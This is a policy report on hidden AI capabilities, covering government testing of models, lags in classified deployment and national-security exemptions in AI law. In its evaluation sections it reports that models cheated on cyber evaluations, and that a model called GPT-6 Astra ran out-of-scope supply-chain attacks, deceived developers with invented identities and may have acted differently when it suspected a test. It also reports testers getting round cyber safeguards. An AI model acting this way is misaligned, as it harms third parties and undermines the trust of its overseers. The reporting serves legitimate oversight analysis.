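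Evaluations can also overstate what a model can do. In July, UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so high scores may need checking.

### What governments receive

Developers remove more safeguards from some of the copies they lend to government testers than from others. Sometimes they only switch off the filters, and the model keeps its trained tendency to refuse. Sometimes they instead provide a helpful-only version, which is trained without that tendency. Anthropic gives its outside evaluators versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both.

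UK AISI says it tests models with filters disabled to measure the most they can do, and that these configurations are not on sale. OpenAI gives the same reason for the institute's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol without cyber filters.

A model for national-security customers has a different purpose, which is to help officials do their work. In 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov for US agencies and said it refuses less often when handling classified material. An ordinary model may refuse to process a document marked secret even when the analyst is authorized to read it. Fewer refusals make the model more useful but not more intelligent, so Claude Gov is weak evidence that agencies have AI capabilities the public lacks.

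It is unclear who can still get Claude Gov. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a blog post, reports that the commerce secretary said "we trust Anthropic" in September 2026, but that two days later a Pentagon official still called the company a "supply chain risk" for defence. The main models with fewer safeguards that the companies now advertise are Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Cyber, which approved private customers can use too.

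### UK AISI's tests of Astra

In September 2026, UK AISI published results for a pre-release copy of GPT-6 Astra with its cyber filters off. In a simulation, the institute gave the model a security test and checked whether it attacked targets outside the test's scope. Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It still occasionally completed such an attack after the institute rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

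This comparison is between different models, so it doesn't show how much of Astra's capability its filters hide. To measure that, the institute would also have to run Astra with the filters on. The figures also depend on willingness as well as skill. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been able to complete more attacks than it attempted. Astra often asked for permission and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. UK AISI thought the main limitation was that Astra might have noticed signs of a simulation and changed its behaviour in response.

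The institute's next major test, Zero Energy, is better evidence of hidden skill. It is a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and the institute published it about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. That result is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. UK AISI described the results as a minimum.

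However, a setup error in the test started the models further inside the network than the researchers intended, as Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

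According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the released model has stricter safeguards. Those safeguards make misuse less likely, but they also hide the ability from ordinary customers.

### One model with and without its safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 come closest to a true paired comparison. Anthropic's system card, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, confirms that they are the same underlying model and gives a score for each on several tests. The table also includes Opus 4.8, the model that answers when Fable 5's filters are triggered.

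| Test | Mythos 5, safeguards off | Fable 5, safeguards on | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (repairing real software) | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a desktop computer) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | 83.8% | Not reported | 78.1% |
| ExploitBench (average share of attack stages) | 78% | Not reported | 40% |
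| Firefox 147 (complete working exploits) | 88.4% | Not reported | 8.8% |

The safeguards hide almost nothing on ordinary software work. Terminal-Bench falls in between, because some of its tasks resemble hacking closely enough to trigger the filters. Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of attempts. If the filters caused all of the 3.7-point drop, they lowered the score by about 18 points on the attempts they interrupted. But with 445 attempts per model, chance could account for some or all of the difference.

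Anthropic did not publish separate hacking scores for Fable 5 because the filters fired so consistently. On ExploitBench, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. If Fable 5 does no better than Opus 4.8 at hacking, a subscriber would see a success rate of about 9% on the Firefox test, while the underlying model can reach 88%. On CyberGym, the same filters would hide fewer than six points, because Opus 4.8 is nearly as good as the underlying model at reproducing known flaws.

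Safeguards also hide more from people who use a model as intended than from people who bypass them. UK AISI's testers got past Fable 5's cyber safeguards for single questions within a few hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get a complete long attack. A skilled attacker might therefore have a better idea of the model's hacking ability than a legislator who uses it through an ordinary subscription.

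### Mythos 5 and biological weapons

Anthropic's strongest statement about hidden ability concerns biology and chemistry. It wrote in June that "the unsafeguarded Mythos 5 can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", meaning the model could help such groups substantially. The company still judged that the model was below its threshold for novel weapons, which requires a model to replace the scarce experts a weapons team would otherwise recruit. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

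The strongest piece of evidence came from a harmless exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all the specialist teams. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

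This is what one would expect if Mythos 5 had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But only six teams took part, and none worked without the model, so the time saved is only an estimate. Planning a defence for crops also differs from making a weapon. Anthropic found that the model was weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from critical errors, both of which would matter a great deal in a real weapons programme.

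Fable 5 users can't check any of this, because their questions about advanced biology go to an older model. The unrestricted version matters for risk even if Anthropic never sells it to anyone dangerous. The company thought that a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt would have a significant chance of gaining access to these abilities, for instance by stealing the model.

### Whether system cards close the gap

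When a system card includes results from tests without safeguards, a careful reader can learn much of what the safeguards would otherwise hide about the model's abilities. Anyone can read in Anthropic's card that Mythos 5 produced a complete Firefox exploit in 221 of 250 attempts, even if they can't produce one themselves. OpenAI reports scores with and without the correction for refusals, and it used a helpful-only version to test for the most dangerous biological abilities.

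Cards show less clearly how much capability the safeguards remove. Anthropic's main results table often has a score for only one of the two versions. For office work, only Fable 5 has a score, so the unrestricted model might do slightly better. Some biology tests used an earlier helpful-only copy that Anthropic did not directly compare with the finished model, although it expected the two to be similar. That copy also showed some tendency to refuse or underperform on a small fraction of tasks.

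The scores in a card also reflect only the elicitation the developer had time for. OpenAI calls its own results a lower bound and says that longer runs, further training or different tools could bring out more capability. A tester who gives up early can also underrate a model. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar error in a test of ChatGPT Agent's defences. CAISI found two flaws in the product and at first thought that attackers couldn't use them, but after more work its staff built an attack that succeeded about half the time.

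Independent tests of models without safeguards are the best check on a developer's card. CAISI was instructed in June to stop publishing. UK AISI's website carries a joint assessment by the two institutes from July, but it was about the hacking ability of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model.

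## Whether government users run newer or older models

The government employees who see a frontier model before the public does are mostly testers. The US Commerce Department's testing centre, UK AISI or the NSA may examine a model before its release, and the American preview lasts up to 30 days. This testing doesn't give other government employees access to the model. Intelligence analysts and soldiers use whatever their agency has bought and approved, which in 2026 was often older than the model they could use at home.

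US law also separates testing from buying. A provision of the annual defence act, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, requires intelligence officials to set standards for secure computers on which agencies can test models "prior to acquisition". It also extends the agencies' AI policies to models "generally available to the public and hosted in classified environments". Congress evidently expected classified networks to run at least some publicly available models.

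### How a model reaches a classified network

The agency first needs a contract with the developer or with a cloud company that resells the model. The two sides may disagree about the price or how the agency can use the model.

The model then needs accreditation for the kind of information it will handle. The Pentagon sorts cloud systems by Impact Level. Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified information, Level 6 covers secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). A model approved only for Level 5 cannot be used with secret documents.

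Even Level 5 involves two agencies. A former defence official quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) compared the process to passing security checks at the Defense Information Systems Agency and the NSA. The first agency builds the environment, and the NSA looks for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out. An official then signs an authority to operate, accepting the remaining risk. Much of the work is paperwork, and Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that the Pentagon is trying out AI agents to do some of it.

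Hardware can cause a further delay, because a frontier model runs on racks of specialised chips and a classified network can use only the machines installed inside it. Until 2026, Claude was one of the few language models approved for the Pentagon's classified networks. That approval depended on a 2024 deal with the data company Palantir and Amazon Web Services, which ran the secure software and cloud (Fortune, 2026).

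Staff then have to move the model into a system with no internet connection, typically by checking the files and transferring them on physical media or through a tightly controlled link. If something breaks, the developer cannot fix it remotely, and an engineer needs a clearance to help on site.

Each update requires repeating much of this work. OpenAI can change the public version of ChatGPT overnight, but an isolated copy stays the same until someone checks and installs a new one. This delay matters more when releases are frequent. Between GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, OpenAI released a new top model about every two months. Officials would have been a version behind about half the time if each model had taken 30 days to reach them, and always at least one version behind if each had taken three months.

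### How long the delays have been

Few public records show when a named model reached a classified network. In May 2024 Microsoft switched on a version of GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies, in a cloud cut off from the internet. The model had been public for 14 months, and the agencies still had to accredit the new system. In November 2024 Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that Claude models, including the 3.5 generation, could run on Palantir's platform for secret data.

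Most of the 2026 dates are for unclassified systems. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT set to join Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform* mentions that GPT-5.4 reached federal users on Amazon's government cloud in June. On 31 August the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil, a military version of ChatGPT, to GenAI.mil, its Level 5 platform. A source told DefenseScoop that ChatGPT Mil offered GPT-5.4 and would "soon" have GPT-5.6 Terra.

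| Model | Public release | When officials got it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | May 2024, top-secret cloud, before accreditation | 14 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | November 2024, platform for secret data | About 5 months |
| GPT-5.4 | About early March 2026 | June 2026, Amazon's government cloud (unclassified) | About 3 months |
| GPT-5.4 | About early March 2026 | 31 August 2026, GenAI.mil (unclassified) | Almost 6 months |
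| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | Not yet on GenAI.mil on 31 August | More than 53 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Never; filtered successor on 9 June 2026 | NSA use reported in April 2026 | At least 40 days ahead of the successor |

The GPT-5.6 row counts from the general release of GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming Terra came out no later. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra three days after the ChatGPT Mil launch, so some Pentagon staff could soon pay for a model at home two generations newer than the one OpenAI supplied at work. At the average rate of progress, a six-month lag corresponds to about 7 points on the Epoch index.

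These figures describe one company's models on two unclassified systems. Google's Gemini had been on GenAI.mil since December 2025, and Google may update it faster. Classified versions probably take longer than unclassified ones because they need more approvals, but they might get priority.

AI suppliers can apparently join classified networks faster than before. New suppliers told Reuters that the military now brings them onto secret and top-secret systems in less than three months, down from 18 months or longer (*Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic*, 2026). This is the suppliers' own account, and it covers only how long a company takes to join. A supplier that has already joined might get its next model approved faster, or might wait just as long for hardware.

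### The Pentagon's 30-day target

The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, adopted a new AI strategy on 9 January 2026. In the memorandum, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old" (Department of War, 2026). He told its digital and AI office to arrange for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, and said that suppliers' ability to meet this schedule would be a primary criterion in future purchases.

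Hegseth's target gives the Pentagon 30 days from a model's public release to provide it to ordinary users. Even if the Pentagon always met the target, those users would get each new model up to a month after the public. The target would make little sense if they already had better models than the public.

The Pentagon has missed the target at least once. GPT-5.6 was still absent from GenAI.mil 53 days after its general release. ChatGPT itself took longer to arrive. Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026) covered the announcement in February, and in June Konkel and Kelley's *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (2026) reported a new launch date. ChatGPT arrived on 31 August, almost seven months after the announcement. It launched with GPT-5.4, which had not been released in February.

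Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has made similar complaints. "The Department of War has historically not deployed AI to its full potential," he said, according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. George Washington University reports that he also said "we're just catching up to that" about the growth in AI capabilities funded by private investment. Michael and Hegseth wanted to speed up purchasing, so they had a reason to make the old system sound slow, but the dates in the table support their complaints.

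Hegseth listed authorities to operate among the "blockers" he wanted removed, and created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't reliably do what their users intend. Some of the delay in accreditation is time spent looking for security problems, so officials could catch up with the public partly by checking less carefully.

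Putting a model on a network also doesn't mean people will use it. When GenAI.mil launched in December 2025, a pop-up on staff computers read "I want YOU to use AI". *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), citing DefenseScoop, reports that at least one senior army official and their colleagues wondered whether hackers had put it there. By the summer the platform had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million.

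### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put models on classified government networks, and it had a $200 million Pentagon contract. It refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. In January, Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts include "any lawful use" terms within 180 days.

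On 27 February Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. In March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove all Anthropic products within 180 days (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, 2026). The order also affected classified work, because the Pentagon was using Claude on classified networks through Maven, a Palantir toolkit.

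Two federal courts then reached different conclusions under different laws. In August a California judge set aside one version of the designation because the statute required sabotage or subversion by an adversary. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other version by two votes to one. It held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude, as the law uses the term, by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's good intentions did not matter. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

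Many military users thought the ban made their tools worse. Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors told Reuters that they were reluctant to give up Claude because they thought it was better than the alternatives. They were used to Claude, so they may have been biased. But Claude Fable 5.1 later scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on Epoch's software engineering index and lower in mathematics, so an organisation that excludes either model's developer will probably lack the best model for some of its work.

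Replacing a model also takes time that could be spent installing a newer one. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* predicted that retraining people who relied on Claude would take much longer than changing the software.

### Eight new suppliers and a presidential memorandum

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on its secret and top-secret networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. Michael said it had been "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner".

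The announcement made the Pentagon seem further along than it was. Breaking Defense reported that some of the companies had contracts while others were still settling the details, and that the Pentagon gave no date for when anyone could use their models. Several of the eight companies mainly supply chips or cloud services, so the list did not represent eight frontier models.

Public accounts conflict on what happened next. In early July Edwards relayed a report that GenAI.mil already hosted several companies' AI at Levels 6 and 7. But in the same article the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said "we're looking at GenAI.mil going to higher classification levels", which suggests it had not yet done so. In August Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026) still described GenAI.mil as a Level 5 platform, and said the department was developing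 its classified AI for combat separately. The July report may have mixed up the two efforts.

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, three days after the executive order on pre-release access. It gave defence and intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to change how they buy AI, with the aim of "closing the capability gap" between what is available to the public and to the national security workforce. The memorandum's remedy was to bring in the most advanced models faster, which makes sense only if the workforce was behind the public.

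The memorandum also gave officials 90 days to draw up a plan for computing resources, including secure facilities for the next generation of AI, but made the facilities depend on funding from Congress. Under another provision, contracts must require companies to get the government's approval before they disable or materially change a system that the forces depend on. This protects soldiers from a supplier that changes a model in the middle of an operation, but it may also slow agencies down, because officials have to approve significant updates.

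Both the January strategy and the June memorandum provided for classified annexes. The public documents are strong evidence that ordinary government users had older models, but they may leave out special projects.

### The NSA and its British counterparts

In April, two people told Axios that the NSA was using Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, and the rest of the department was under orders to remove Anthropic's products. One of the sources said that others in the department were using Mythos too. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond.

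The report relies on unnamed sources, but the New York Times later described the NSA's experiments with Mythos in some detail. The NSA was therefore very probably ahead of the public, which did not get even a filtered successor until June. But it was not ahead of Anthropic's staff or the Glasswing partners.

It is unclear what the NSA was using the model for in April, though Axios noted that other organisations mostly used it to search their own systems for weaknesses. It is also unclear whether the model ran on a classified network. If NSA staff used it through Anthropic's service, they could have started almost at once, without waiting for the accreditation and hardware that delay everyone else. They would then have had a very new model but could not have given it secret data.

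The ban did not necessarily make this use improper. Memorandum 11 later allowed agency heads to grant waivers of up to a year for companies whose contracts they would otherwise have to end. Permitted reasons include testing and "threat intelligence sharing". An agency head must report each waiver to two White House advisers, but the memorandum does not require anyone to tell the public.

There is less evidence about British use. Axios wrote in a single sentence that the NSA's counterparts in the United Kingdom had said they could use Mythos through UK AISI. UK AISI's published tests confirm that the institute had the model in April. The tests don't show whether British intelligence analysts used it for their own work or only helped to test it.

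### Who is ahead and who is behind

Access to newer models varies within agencies as well as between them. In September David Imbordino, who heads the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, said the agency was still looking at ways to have AI sort through far more of its bulk intelligence data, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. He expected AI to help analysts connect scattered information much faster than current methods, which can take days or weeks. The NSA's hacking specialists had used Mythos Preview by then, but many of its analysts may have had nothing comparable.

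The Commerce Department's testing centre, UK AISI and a small part of the NSA are ahead of the public on some models, usually by weeks or a few months. Most Pentagon staff are behind the public. Those using OpenAI's models on GenAI.mil were almost six months behind at the end of August, and they can't always choose something newer. The Navy requires generative AI work with sensitive unclassified information to be done on GenAI.mil.

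Users of the Pentagon's classified networks are probably behind as well, since they face more steps to get new models and have been losing access to Claude, but nobody has published the dates that would settle it. Even less is known about the CIA and other intelligence agencies. When Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, spoke publicly in August, he did not say which models his agency relies on (Bennet, 2026, *NSA Deputy Director Tim Kosiba Details Agency’s Push for Access*).

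If most officials use models that the public has had for months, outsiders would probably learn little about what the best AI can do from seeing inside the classified networks. They would learn more from the testers' unpublished results.

### Old models, secret work

Outsiders might still learn a lot about how the government uses AI. In May the Defense Department told Congress that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used GenAI.mil to write a complete set of orders for a large exercise. Nine writers did it in six weeks, whereas a much larger staff would normally take six to nine months. The department chose this example and did not report a controlled comparison. But Gemini was the only model on the platform at the time, so a product that anyone could try had apparently made this planning at least four times as fast.

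That use became public because officials wanted to advertise it. On a classified network, someone could connect the same model to intercepted messages, satellite images or software that helps choose targets. Outsiders could still try the model themselves, so its capability would not be hidden, but they might not know it was being used where its mistakes could get someone killed.

A year-old model that reads millions of private messages could do more harm to civil liberties than the newest model in a testing laboratory. Benchmark scores don't measure this harm, which depends on the data, the permissions and how carefully people check the output.

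Training a model on secret data can also create some hidden capability, whereas giving it a secret report to summarise does not change the model. In early 2026 the Pentagon was planning to let companies train versions of their models on classified data. A model trained that way might recognise a foreign radar better than any public model, even if it was older and worse at almost everything else.

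In July, Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, accused the Defense Department of expanding military AI, including in the war with Iran, without telling Congress or the public "how these tools are used at all" (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026). She also said it had released no meaningful information about contract terms that would prevent misuse. Warren is a critic of the administration, and some committees may have had secret briefings that she could not mention. But the department could publish its contract terms and the general purposes of its AI systems without revealing a target or a source. That would tell the public much more about the risk than a model's version number would.

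## National-security exemptions in AI laws

AI laws could force agencies and developers to reveal information they would rather keep secret, but many of these laws exempt national security, and some also exempt unreleased models. The harm from an exemption depends on what the public would have learned without it. An exemption may hide a use, such as an army's use of a familiar chatbot to help choose targets, or an ability, such as an unreleased model's success rate at hacking. National-security exemptions mostly hide uses, while rules that protect companies' secrets hide more about abilities.

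### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and for AI systems, the finished products built around those models. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by ministries or private contractors. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amendments to the Act that came into force in July 2026. The exemption remains in the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

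The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify points out in *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Tech Policy Press) that the Act applies once someone uses a military system for civilian purposes, "even briefly".

In 2026, the exemption in Article 2(3) hid very little that the Act would otherwise have made public. Without it, Europeans would mainly have learned how AI systems are used. The Act's strictest duties for lawful systems, including registration in an EU database, apply to "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. The list of high-risk uses does not include weapons or military intelligence, so a targeting system would not have been in the database even without the exemption. The July amendments also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

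The Act covers police and border agencies, but they register their high-risk systems in a non-public section of the database. Statewatch's *Cop out* raises concerns about uses such as assigning asylum seekers to detention centres, although it identified no agency using AI for that at the time. If an agency started to, the asylum seekers affected could not look up the system in the database, though regulators could.

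Article 2(3) mentions only AI systems, whereas the Act's exemptions for research also mention models. A company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe therefore has to meet the duties for models even if a defence ministry is one of its customers. But those duties make little information about a model's abilities public. The developer must write technical documentation that includes its test results. The AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises these models) and national authorities can request this documentation but must keep it confidential. The developer has to publish only a summary of the training content.

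The Commission also publishes a list of models with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Readers can learn from the list that a model is large, but not how well it can hack.

Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice that goes further, but it leaves them plenty of room to disclose little. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories publish a summary of their safety report on a model "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one.

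### Europe's exemption for research

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a company releases a model, except for tests in real-world conditions. This exemption can hide a model's abilities. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for about a month before the company published the model's system card, and the Act's documentation requirements for models sold in Europe would not have applied during that month.

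One possible exception is that a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the test for systemic risk, which could happen during training. The developer might argue that Article 2(8) exempts it from this duty until the model is released. Even if the Commission won that argument, only the Commission would receive the notification.

The rules are less clear for a model that a company never releases. According to Recital 97, an explanatory note at the front of the Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), the duties for models do not apply to some purely internal uses, but models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The recital then excludes models that a company uses only for research, development and prototyping before release. Kwon and Casper argue that a model that helps build commercial products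 is not doing pure research, so the Act should cover it. This reading is sensible, since a company could otherwise call almost any internal use research, but it is untested.

### Reasons and objections in Europe

Governments wanted the military exemption because the EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Recital 24 adds that international law already governs armed forces. The exemption was also practical, since few governments would let officials in Brussels inspect a weapon system, and a law that required it might never have passed.

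Civil-society groups objected to the exemption early. In 2022 ECNL's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* proposed narrowing it. The Commission's first draft exempted only military systems, but the final version also covers defence and national security. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, a legal critique, argues that the final exemption contradicts earlier rulings by EU courts and that national security is hard to separate from ordinary public security. In a 2020 case brought by the campaign group Privacy International, the EU's highest court held that EU privacy law still applied when a government ordered phone companies to hand over data for national security. Article 2(3) of the AI Act, by contrast, exempts private companies doing national-security work as well as the government.

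The critics are right that a loosely defined exemption could spread. A police force could call its monitoring of protesters national security, and people would be less likely to find out about it. This is a serious objection to hiding how AI is used. It has less to do with whether Europeans know what the best models can do, because the police would probably be using a model that anyone can buy.

### The Council of Europe convention

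In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature. The United States, Britain and the EU all signed it.

Article 3 of the treaty excludes national defence completely. Countries also don't have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The treaty doesn't cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

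Without these exemptions, the treaty would require a country to document security systems that could significantly affect human rights, give that information to authorised bodies and, where appropriate, tell the people affected. Someone wrongly placed on a watch list might then learn that software had put them there. The treaty does not require anyone to publish a model's test scores, so its exemptions hide almost nothing about how capable the most advanced models are.

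### American rules for agencies' own AI

US agencies publish yearly lists of how they use AI. The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 (2025) continued this practice and required agencies to test "high-impact" systems and assess their effects before using them. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish lists. The memorandum also does not apply to AI in national security systems, a legal category that includes computers used for intelligence work, military command and weapons, but not routine payroll software.

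An entry in these lists describes a system's purpose and how far the agency has got with it. If the NSA had published a list in April 2026, it might have confirmed Axios' report that the agency was using Mythos Preview, and perhaps shown why. But readers would have learned more about the model's hacking ability from Anthropic's system card, which was already public.

The exemption has kept important uses of AI from the public, though. The public learned much of what it knows about the Pentagon's use of Claude on classified networks through leaks and a contract dispute. People could have learned directly from a published list that the military relied on the model.

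Section 6603 of the 2026 defence authorisation act partly addresses this problem, but only inside the government. It extends intelligence agencies' AI policies to public models on classified networks. It also requires an official to set testing standards in proportion to risk, with benchmarks for uses such as translation and object recognition, according to the text in ETO AGORA. The section does not require agencies to publish any results.

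A publication rule would have produced some useful test results. If an agency had found that a popular model mistranslated one in ten intercepted messages, the public could have learned about the model's error rate and the danger of relying on it. But these tests would have covered models already on the market. They would have shown how well those models perform unfamiliar tasks, but would not have revealed a more capable one.

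### Freedom of information

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a US agency. The agency may refuse if an exemption applies, but it must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. Four exemptions matter most for tests of AI models.

| Exemption | What it protects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Properly classified information | The threshold for a covered frontier model |
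| 3 | Information that another law keeps secret | The NSA's activities |
| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential business information | A developer's internal scores |
| 5 | Internal advice and drafts | A memo on whether a model seems dangerous |

The third exemption is particularly broad for the NSA because a 1959 law lets the agency withhold even unclassified information about its activities. If the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre ran the same unclassified test, the NSA could cite that law to refuse a request for the score, while the centre would need another reason.

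The fourth exemption became easier to use in 2019, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* that business information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Many lower courts had also asked whether disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. A developer that shares its scores under a testing agreement can easily meet the new standard.

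The law is less clear about scores that the government produces itself, because the fourth exemption covers only information that an agency obtained from someone else. In 1969 Consumers Union sued for the results of the Veterans Administration's hearing aid tests, and a federal court in New York held that the exemption did not protect the results. By the same reasoning, the testing centre's own score for an AI model might not be a trade secret. A developer could argue that the score would reveal something about its confidential model, and officials could classify the result if disclosure would damage national security.

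Members of Congress are in a better legal position than the public, because the act does not authorise agencies to withhold information from Congress. In practice, committees are much more successful than individual members at getting secret documents.

Europeans can ask the Commission for documents too. The Commission must normally refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The exception for public security has no such public-interest test. A request for a developer's safety report might therefore lead to a long argument about trade secrets, but a request should fail at once if releasing the document would threaten public security.

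### California and New York

The American state laws target developers and require them to publish more than Europe's AI Act does. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) has very similar rules and takes effect in January 2027.

Developers that release a new or substantially modified frontier model in California must publish a transparency report. According to ZwillGen, large developers must also use the report to summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, give the results, and say whether outside evaluators took part. A system card can satisfy these requirements. California now legally requires what the biggest companies were mostly doing already, which would make it harder for them to stop.

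Developers may remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain what they remove and keep it for at least five years, as Glassman notes in *California's SB 53*. This is much better for readers than a complete exemption. If a developer says it removed a hacking score for security reasons, readers at least know that the score exists, and an investigator may later be able to see it.

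Under the law, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, and a government agency is a third party. If a company supplied a new frontier model only to the CIA, it would in principle have to publish a report about it.

Under California's law, giving someone a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment, so the pre-release access that governments get for testing does not trigger a report. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. If a classified contract forbade the company from revealing that a model existed, the company would have a strong argument for publishing nothing. Such contracts could hide what a model can do as well as how it is used, and the public might not know that the state's disclosure rule no longer applied.

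### Confidential reports on internal models

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53 Creating New Requirements for Developers*. Kwon and Casper add that developers must assess the risk before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but that neither state's law defines the word. A company could therefore use a model for weeks before deciding that the rule applied.

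Officials may not learn much from the summaries either. Charnock and colleagues note that neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies what a developer should disclose about internal models, so one company could send a detailed comparison with its public products and another only two pages of general reassurance. SB 53 gives officials no independent way to check developers' statements, although the California report by Bommasani and colleagues, published before the law passed, had recommended a "trust but verify" approach.

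Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Each report must state whether the incident involved internal use, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. State officials may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor or federal agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and national security.

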